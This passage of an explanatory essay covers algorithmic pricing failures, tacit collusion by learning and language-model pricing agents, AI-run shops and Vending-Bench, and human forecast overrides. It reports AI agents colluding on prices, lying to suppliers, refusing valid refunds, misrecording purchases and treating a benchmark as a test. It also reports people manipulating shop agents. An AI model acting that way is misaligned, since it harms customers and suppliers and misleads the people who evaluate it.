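Prices can keep rising or falling, or they can settle at a level that suits sellers better than customers. In the best-known case of runaway prices, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried in April 2011 to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

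### The $23.7 million book

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes watching two sellers' prices for the same book rise and working out their pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath seems to have wanted the lowest price by a tiny margin. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath did. But one round of both rules multiplies the price by

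0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is growth of about 26.8% a day. If the price started at $100, the number of rounds n needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52

The whole spiral could have taken less than eight weeks, with the price below $1 million for more than five of them. The pricing rules also fit the later prices closely. Applying them for eight rounds, starting from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded early on, gives a price within $50 of the peak. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97.

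In general, if one seller charges a times its rival's price and the rival charges b times the first seller's, each round multiplies both prices by ab. This product is the gain of the loop. Prices grow without limit when it is above 1 and shrink towards zero when it is below 1. The book's cost and the amount buyers would pay for it make no difference, because neither rule includes them.

Tying a pricing rule to cost or demand lowers the gain, just as prices from an outside market did for the toy forecaster in the first section. If bordeebook had averaged its usual price with a fixed $100 estimate of the book's value, its price would have settled at about $137. A weight of just over 21% on the estimate would have been enough to stop the spiral.

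### Prices that fell to a penny

The book spiral probably lost the sellers a few sales at most. Falling prices are more dangerous because customers will buy at the mistaken price. On 12 December 2014, between 7pm and 8pm, thousands of items on Amazon's UK site dropped to as little as 1p. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically adjusts prices to keep them competitive.

It is unclear whether the sellers' prices were responding to each other. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described a "self-reinforcing loop", but Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the cause was still unknown. RepricerExpress said only that a problem had sent incorrect prices to Amazon. A price war could have brought prices down to a penny only if it was very fast or the cuts were very deep. Two sellers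 who each undercut the other by 1% per round would need about 360 rounds to take a £12.99 board game down to a penny, or one round every 10 seconds for an hour. A bug that sent wrong prices directly to Amazon seems at least as likely as a price war.

*Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices* (Neate, 2014) reports that Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, received 1,600 orders within the hour. One buyer bought 95 board games at 99p each instead of £12.99. Le Corre feared losing more than £100,000 of stock, and Amazon had already marked over £30,000 of the orders as dispatched. Judith Blackford, a fancy-dress seller, reported losing about £20,000.

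How much a seller could recover depended mostly on whether the goods had shipped. Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of orders. According to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, sellers could cancel unshipped orders, but they had to honor shipped ones and were expected to pay Amazon's shipping fee as well. This hurt sellers who stored their stock with Amazon, because Amazon shipped it quickly.

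The director of the video game retailer Go2Games estimated that the 1p pricing fault had affected £358,000 of stock, City A.M.'s *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* reported. Go2Games stopped the orders from its own warehouse, but not about £11,000 worth of orders that Amazon dispatched, for which customers had paid £146.59. Some buyers returned their items after the company appealed to them. By 17 December, Go2Games still had no firm answer about compensation from Amazon or RepricerExpress, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*.

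The week before, Amazon had told its UK sellers that from January 2015 they would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept Amazon's default error checks.

### Why a seller might not undercut its rival

When algorithms settle on prices that are moderately too high and stay there, the problem is much harder to notice than when they price a mattress at a penny or a textbook at a million dollars.

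Economists compare such prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more today by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the companies would charge to maximise their combined profit. Prices between the two are more profitable for sellers than the competitive price, but each seller is tempted to undercut the others and take their customers.

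Fear of retaliation can outweigh the temptation to undercut a rival. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $150 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $190 a week until its rival responds, and then both earn $90 a week for two weeks before prices recover. If the rival responds after one week, the undercutter earns $370 over three weeks instead of $450, so it would have earned more by keeping its price high. If the rival takes four weeks to respond, the undercutter comes out ahead, earning $940 over six weeks instead of $900.

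Pricing software can respond to a rival's price cut within minutes. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that this leaves the company that cut its price very little time to profit, which makes high prices easier to sustain. Economists call it tacit collusion when companies keep prices high in this way without communicating.

### Simulated sellers that learned to retaliate

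Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning algorithms would discover this strategy by themselves. Two simulated companies sold similar products and chose from 15 prices in each period. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much profit to expect from every price in every situation. The situation, or state, was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 states and 3,375 entries in the table. After choosing price a in state s, the algorithm updates one entry:

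new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ sets how much weight future profit gets. The algorithms first chose prices at random, then gradually switched to whichever price had the highest entry. They were given no information about how demand worked or that they had a competitor.

The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% for the competitive level to 100% for the monopoly level. They tried 10,000 combinations of settings and ran 1,000 sessions for each. Average profits were between 70% and 90% on this scale, depending on the settings.

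High prices alone don't prove collusion, because algorithms that had failed to learn might also charge too much. So Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. The other algorithm cut its price in response, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54, close to the competitive price of about 1.47. Both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

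Prices were also close to competitive when retaliation could not work, either because the algorithms had no memory of past prices or because they placed little value on future profit. This is good evidence that retaliation kept prices high in the other sessions. Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. In the main experiment, profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

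### Would it take too long in practice?

With mid-range settings, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Few companies would tolerate years of partly random prices, and competitors could exploit an algorithm while it was still learning.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before the algorithms had finished learning, and that companies could train their software in simulations first. But an algorithm trained against one opponent has to learn to coordinate again when it faces another. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, profits dropped from 85% to about 20% of the way to monopoly levels. Profits then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still mean months. These replies weaken the objection, but it remains serious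 for algorithms that learn this slowly.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, when they already had to report every price change to a public database. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these data to compare profit margins before and after stations adopted the software.

The researchers couldn't see which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations. Better-run stations might be more profitable and also more likely to buy new software. To allow for this, the researchers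 based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since a brand's decision should depend less on conditions at any single station.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, as Clark and Ershov, two of the co-authors, summarise the results. The pattern across markets is more revealing:

| Type of local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No increase |
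| Two or three stations, only some adopted | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopted | Almost 40% higher than where none adopted |

If the software had only improved demand predictions, stations with no local competitors should have benefited too. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In an earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) put the increase in two-station markets at 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

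The draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the software was learning. But it can't have learned from scratch the way Calvano's algorithms did, because even a station that changed its price every 15 minutes would make only about 35,000 changes in a year. The commercial software may have learned faster or trained on old data. Competing stations may also have bought the same product, which could coordinate their prices directly. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody outside the industry knows which stations used which software. So the evidence that competition weakened is stronger than the evidence about how it happened.

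### Language models need no training period

A language model can start setting prices immediately. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market like the one in Calvano's study. In each of 300 periods, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could also write notes to themselves for the next period. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was an AI system.

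The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Average prices in the last 50 periods were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first version confirmed, when asked, that lower prices increase sales, so the wording probably changed what they emphasised rather than what information they had.

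If prices change hourly, three hundred periods is less than two weeks, so the objection about slow learning does not apply here. GPT-4 is now an old model, but according to the August 2026 version of the paper, the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for companies using different pricing algorithms.

Fish and colleagues then investigated why the agents kept prices high. They went back to early periods of the 42 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence, taken from another run, about avoiding price wars. This led the agent to set substantially higher prices. The experiment shows that such notes can raise prices, but it does not show how often they did so in the original runs. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars by name, though 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one.

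### How much depends on the set-up

Critics of the Q-learning experiments argued that the results depended on how the algorithms were designed. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that a design choice could greatly change how far prices rose above the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the algorithms in that study explored prices mechanically, and that algorithms that explore at random do learn to collude. Even if this is right, a company's choice of algorithm can still greatly affect prices.

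Recent work supports the critics on this point. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. It paired seven common learning algorithms in every combination, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price after 10 million periods. The seven did not include Q-learning, which Calvano's algorithms used. Those algorithms had kept profits at least 77% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level when the products were identical, so the difference in results probably comes more from the algorithms than from the market.

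Slow learning can also delay competition. Algorithms that learned only from their own results needed a median of about 600,000 periods to settle near the competitive price. When both algorithms also used each other's prices to work out what other choices would have earned, they settled within 10,000 periods. Customers who buy before prices settle get little benefit from the eventual competitive price.

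The prices that language models set also depended on how Bichler and colleagues used them. Agents that were given the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price every period kept prices high. In another set-up, agents were given only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 periods. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

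In experiments that paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price very high while the other learned to charge a little less and take the customers. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales and then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them above cost. A regulator who read only the agents' instructions, or checked only which model they used, could miss such differences in behavior.

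The number of sellers also affects whether prices settle at a high level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports 10 games with each number of sellers, using a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained high prices, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers never reached them within 1,000 rounds. The evidence therefore suggests the risk is greatest in markets with few sellers who can see one another's prices, such as petrol stations in a small town.

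### A success for the company, a failure for its customers

Zillow's and Cisco's failures eventually showed up as losses, but algorithms that keep prices too high increase profits. A company that judged its pricing system by profit alone would therefore count the harm to its customers as an improvement. For example, a petrol station whose margin rose by 40% after it bought new software would have good reason to renew the licence, and its profit forecasts might also be accurate.

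A company or regulator would have to look for other evidence. It could compare margins in places with and without local competitors, as Assad and colleagues did, because an increase that appears only where there are rivals suggests weaker competition. It could also run the algorithm in a simulated market, force a competitor to undercut it and watch the response, as in Calvano's study. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could run similar tests before companies use an algorithm. Because matching a price cut can be ordinary competition, the strongest evidence would be a temporary price war after which both prices return to a high level.

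### The law, and the example of RealPage

Competition law mainly targets agreements between companies. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that independently adopting pricing software would not break the law in most countries, even if competing algorithms then keep prices high without communicating.

Competitors face more legal risk when they share software or data through the same supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and plaintiffs in more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused it of helping landlords coordinate on higher rents. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a company they all deal with. The US Justice Department also sued RealPage in 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current non-public data to set rents. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

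The RealPage case concerns a shared product with access to private data, so it leaves open how courts will treat separate AI agents that each watch public prices. Agents that can send messages may create a more familiar legal problem. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a February 2026 report by the AI testing company Andon Labs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. The model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". Employees of competing companies who exchanged such messages could face prosecution in many countries.

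Agents don't always try this. In the supply-chain games that Amar ran, none proposed a side deal involving money. But the agents had been told that such deals were banned and that violations would be recorded, and the companies were one another's suppliers and customers rather than competitors. The keyword search for such proposals could also have missed some.

US officials have indicated that companies can't avoid responsibility by blaming their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official who works on criminal enforcement, in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

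## How have AI agents done when put in charge of real shops?

Most agents put in charge of real shops have lost money, although the simplest shops have improved a lot. An agent running a snack shop in an office went from losses in early 2025 to mostly profitable weeks by the end of that year. Another agent, running a San Francisco boutique, had not made a profit four months after the shop opened. Agents in simulated supply chains only have to manage stock, but agents running shops also deal with customers who ask for favours, and many of the early losses began with such a request.

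### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. An agent nicknamed Claudius, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it.

Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout, email wholesalers and keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge, and they posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

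Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business. The shop's net value fell over the trial, most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and then priced them below cost. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted them prices without checking what the cubes cost, which left the shop open to adverse selection, since customers would tend to buy when the price was too low.

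Claudius also gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, the list price has to be a third above cost to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced it would drop discount codes, then brought them back within days.

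Claudius also made mistakes that no customer had talked it into. For a time, it told customers to send money to a Venmo account that it had made up. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. It raised a price because of strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. At the end of March, it began claiming to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. It stopped the next day, and Anthropic does not know what caused this.

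### Which change made the shop profitable?

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agents rarely had a losing week by the end of the second phase. By then they were running machines in San Francisco, New York and London, but they still could not reliably make a profit on some of the most popular items.

By then, Anthropic had replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5. It had also given Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list that showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent took over custom merchandise, and a third acted as chief executive.

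The company kept adjusting the set-up, so we can't tell from the profits alone how much each change contributed. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, according to Anthropic, so even an unchanged agent might have lost less money.

Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer delivery estimates, which were more realistic. Anthropic's view is plausible, because the cube losses came from quoting a price before checking the cost. But a procedure works only if the agent has a tool to look up costs and follows the instruction every time, so the newer models and tools may explain some of the improvement. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and procedures, and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, would help separate the effects.

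The agent acting as chief executive, Seymour Cash, was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved about eight of every nine requests for lenient treatment. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

That exchange could easily have lost money. Suppose an item sells for $20. A 25% discount gives up $5, while a full refund gives up $20 if the customer keeps the item. Eliminating 80 out of every 100 discounts saves $400, and tripling refunds costs an extra $40 for each refund the shop used to make. If the shop had previously made more than 10 refunds for every 100 discounts, the extra refunds would have cost more than it saved on discounts.

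Anthropic judged that the chief executive agent wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". The merchandise agent did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work that let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

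One episode shows how little protection the second agent provided. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, the middle of the range of wholesale prices it had found. If the January price was higher, the shop would owe the engineer the difference, which would be $60 at 80 cents a pound, the top of the range. Cash was using current prices as a forecast for January, and neither agent objected. They dropped the plan only after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

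### Customers who tried to break the system

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the original and the improved set-ups in their newsroom. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The Journal wrote that the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg story republished by Accounting Today.

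The reporters were trying to make the agent fail, so their results are weak evidence of how much it would lose with ordinary customers. But a shop open to the public can't choose its customers, and one person who discovers a trick can share it. Anthropic's account does not give separate results for the two set-ups, so we can't tell whether the improvements held outside its own offices.

A later agent, Vendo, was harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had it buy supplies for attendees, and about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break it. One editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). It also refused to buy firearms and edible insects.

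This is only weak evidence that agents have become better at resisting bad deals. Even the original Claudius refused orders for sensitive items, but it gave in when people asked for discounts, which sound harmless. Vendo also lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the agent did well with a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

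### A boutique with a lease and staff

On 10 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. The company told Luna to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the painters, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

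The shop sold books, prints, games, candles and its own branded goods. Luna's founders considered it fairly good at managing stock, but it ordered too many scented candles. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for merchandise and put them on sale. A poor forecast of demand could explain the extra candles, but the seat covers went on sale because Luna lost track of why it had bought them.

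Staffing also caused problems. Accounting Today reports that Luna decided not to staff the shop as planned during a busy weekend, then reversed the decision after employees objected. Andon Labs had to work out how to pay people for shifts that Luna cancelled at short notice. SFist reports that Luna paid two female employees $2 an hour less than their male colleague, Felix Johnson, and attributed the difference to his greater retail experience. Johnson told Bloomberg that he had negotiated his pay up from $21 to $24. Both explanations could be true, but an agent that raises pay for whoever asks may create an unintended pay gap.

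Two weeks after opening, the shop had lost about $13,000. The agent, Luna, wrote on its website, in *On Running a Real Business*, that revenue was growing and that it had started a book club. Luna estimated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even. If that meant sales, the estimate was probably too low. Rent is about $250 a day, and the other $250 would pay for about 11 hours of work at $22 to $24 an hour, leaving nothing for stock. The estimate makes more sense if it refers to sales minus the cost of goods, or if it leaves out wages, which Andon Labs legally pays.

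*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-August the shop had made sales but still no profit. The fired worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had forgotten it. It responded with warnings and extra training until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

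Many new shops take more than four months to make a profit, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison, so the lack of profit doesn't prove that the AI managed badly. The shop was also unusual in that many visitors came to see the AI, and the store lead said the staff were not pushing sales, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Curious visitors may buy less than ordinary shoppers, but without the publicity the shop might have had far fewer visitors.

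Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A better forecast of sandwich sales would not have prevented either mistake.

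### Running the same business repeatedly

Each real shop is a single run, so luck could explain much of its result. Andon Labs also has a repeatable simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which agents ran a vending machine. Results varied greatly between runs with the same model. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests that other researchers have since built for online shops and a supermarket.

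The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email and stocks the machine. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. An agent is eliminated if it cannot pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end. The table shows selected results from the September 2026 leaderboard, which averages five runs for each model.

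| Model | Average final balance | Margin | Margin as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ±$1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ±$2,094 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ±$1,181 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ±$1,338 | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ±$1,604 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ±$373 | 5% |

If the margins are standard deviations between runs, about one Opus 5 run in six would finish below $9,100. If they are standard errors of the average, individual runs vary about 2.2 times as much, and about one in six would finish below $6,500. Either way, Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is very weak evidence that it performs better.

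Newer models don't always earn more. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports six runs for each model. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. But Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, ranked only 12th. It identified the situation as a test and had memorized details of the benchmark's paper, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trick by the testers. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and negotiated weakly. Its low score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. The same problem could inflate other models' scores if they use memorized details of the simulation to set better prices.

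Some of the money also came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when it had paid another $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure available or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The instructions told agents that only their final bank balance would count, so such conduct improves their score unless the simulated suppliers and customers punish it. A real shop that acted this way could lose its suppliers or end up in court.

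The simulation also provides customers, whereas a real business has to find them. *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from Andon Labs, lets models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and run them with real money. An early snapshot lists 15 businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes. Five of them had made 12 sales in total, and the other ten had made none. All 15 were losing money, with losses of $18 to $503 each. New businesses often start with losses, so these losses don't show that the ideas were bad.

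### Which mistakes have shrunk?

Comparing the shops over time is difficult because the jobs became harder as the models improved. Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from the companies involved. Anthropic makes the models behind Claudius and Luna, and Andon Labs earns its money by testing AI. All seven vending machines described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) were at AI companies or related businesses, whose employees know how language models fail and enjoy making them fail. The amounts of money were also small. Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that he didn't think people could do much better than the agent at running a vending machine, but testing that would require comparing the agent with a person running one.

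Calculation errors have probably shrunk the most. The original Claudius often didn't check what an item had cost, but the later version reliably set profitable prices. Newer models may not be the main reason, because a list of each item's purchase price would help any model. Record-keeping errors have been more persistent. Claudius invented a payment account, and more than a year later Luna forgot its own attendance policy and Vendo recorded purchases it had never made.

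It is less clear whether agents have become better at resisting persuasion. Claudius gave fewer discounts in the second phase, but its customers also asked for them less often. At Andon Market, one customer talked Luna into giving away a sweatshirt, while a reporter who tried to get a candle failed, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's concessions came from training models to be helpful. The refused refunds in Vending-Bench show that agents can also refuse requests they should grant, so fewer concessions don't necessarily mean better judgement.

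There is little sign that forecasting errors have shrunk, partly because the more successful shops avoided forecasting. When customers pay before Claudius orders a custom item, it doesn't have to predict how many it will sell, whereas a boutique has to stock its shelves before customers arrive. Andon Labs attributes the best Vending-Bench scores to steady work throughout the year and to buying goods cheaply, not to better predictions of demand.

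Luna made one forecast that outsiders could check. In April it predicted that the shop would turn a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop did not turn a profit in that time.

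## When do human overrides improve on an algorithm, and when do they make it worse?

Overrides tend to help when a person knows something important that the algorithm doesn't, and to hurt when the person is only reacting to data the algorithm already has. The two cases are hard to tell apart because people who override an algorithm usually believe they know better. But experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando suggest that a company can often predict which overrides will lose money before it allows them.

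### How a weaker forecaster can still help

Statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' judgements with formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Predicting a diagnosis is different from predicting sales, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an experienced buyer will beat the software.

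An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm on average can still improve particular forecasts by using information the algorithm lacks. A bakery's software may usually predict Saturday sales well from past Saturdays, but have no data on a marathon that will close the street this Saturday. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* gives the examples of a supplier's strike, a weather event and a competitor running short of stock.

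The adjustment doesn't have to be precise to improve the forecast. If the software forecasts 100 loaves and the manager raises this to 140, the new forecast is closer whenever the bakery sells more than 120. In general, a change in the right direction reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the change needed, while a change in the wrong direction always increases it.

A model's poor forecasts are not enough reason to override it. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* says that models predict poorly when uncertainty is high or past data are limited, so managers have a chance to add what they know. But in a retail field experiment, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found that people were least likely to improve forecasts with short horizons and high uncertainty, and helped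 most with long horizons and low uncertainty. A likely reason is that people can't predict random swings in next week's sales either, whereas a planner may know in March that a new shop will open in September.

### Raising and lowering company forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust the software's predictions of demand. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones.

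An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies made pharmaceuticals, food or household products, and their planners changed 61% to 92% of the monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer whose planners changed 8% to 14% of weekly forecasts. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that planners changed.

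| Change to forecast | Error before | Error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised it | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers lowered it | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer raised it | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer lowered it | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the change was in the right direction about half the time. Their smaller increases were right only 36% of the time.

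The averages make raised forecasts look somewhat worse than they were. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by any amount, so a few products that barely sold can push up the average. The median error of the manufacturers' raised forecasts fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but the retailer's median error doubled.

Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism. When the manufacturers' planners had just changed a forecast in the wrong direction and then raised the next one, they were wrong again 43% of the time. Planners may also have expected the right events at the wrong time, but then a change that was wrong one month should usually have been right the next.

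The successful reductions don't necessarily show that the planners had valuable information. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate on average than either the software or the planners. If planners are mostly correcting bad software, the company could replace the software and let the planners concentrate on events that no software could know about.

### Experiments that measured the effect on profit

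The best evidence on overrides comes from experiments that measured profit, because a more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability overall, by 5.77% according to the published version. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This makes sense if the tool learned from past sales, because newer parts have less sales history.

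Zalando, an online retailer, tested overrides on a much larger scale in two randomised experiments, reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. Every week, the company's algorithm chose a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialised in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, could replace the algorithm's discount with a deeper one, which then applied in every country. These overrides affected about 7% of prices but 15% of revenue.

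Before each experiment, the researchers ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margins they expected at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. They then blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products without informing the managers who had proposed them. The table shows how blocking affected products that would otherwise have had an override.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
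|---|---|---|
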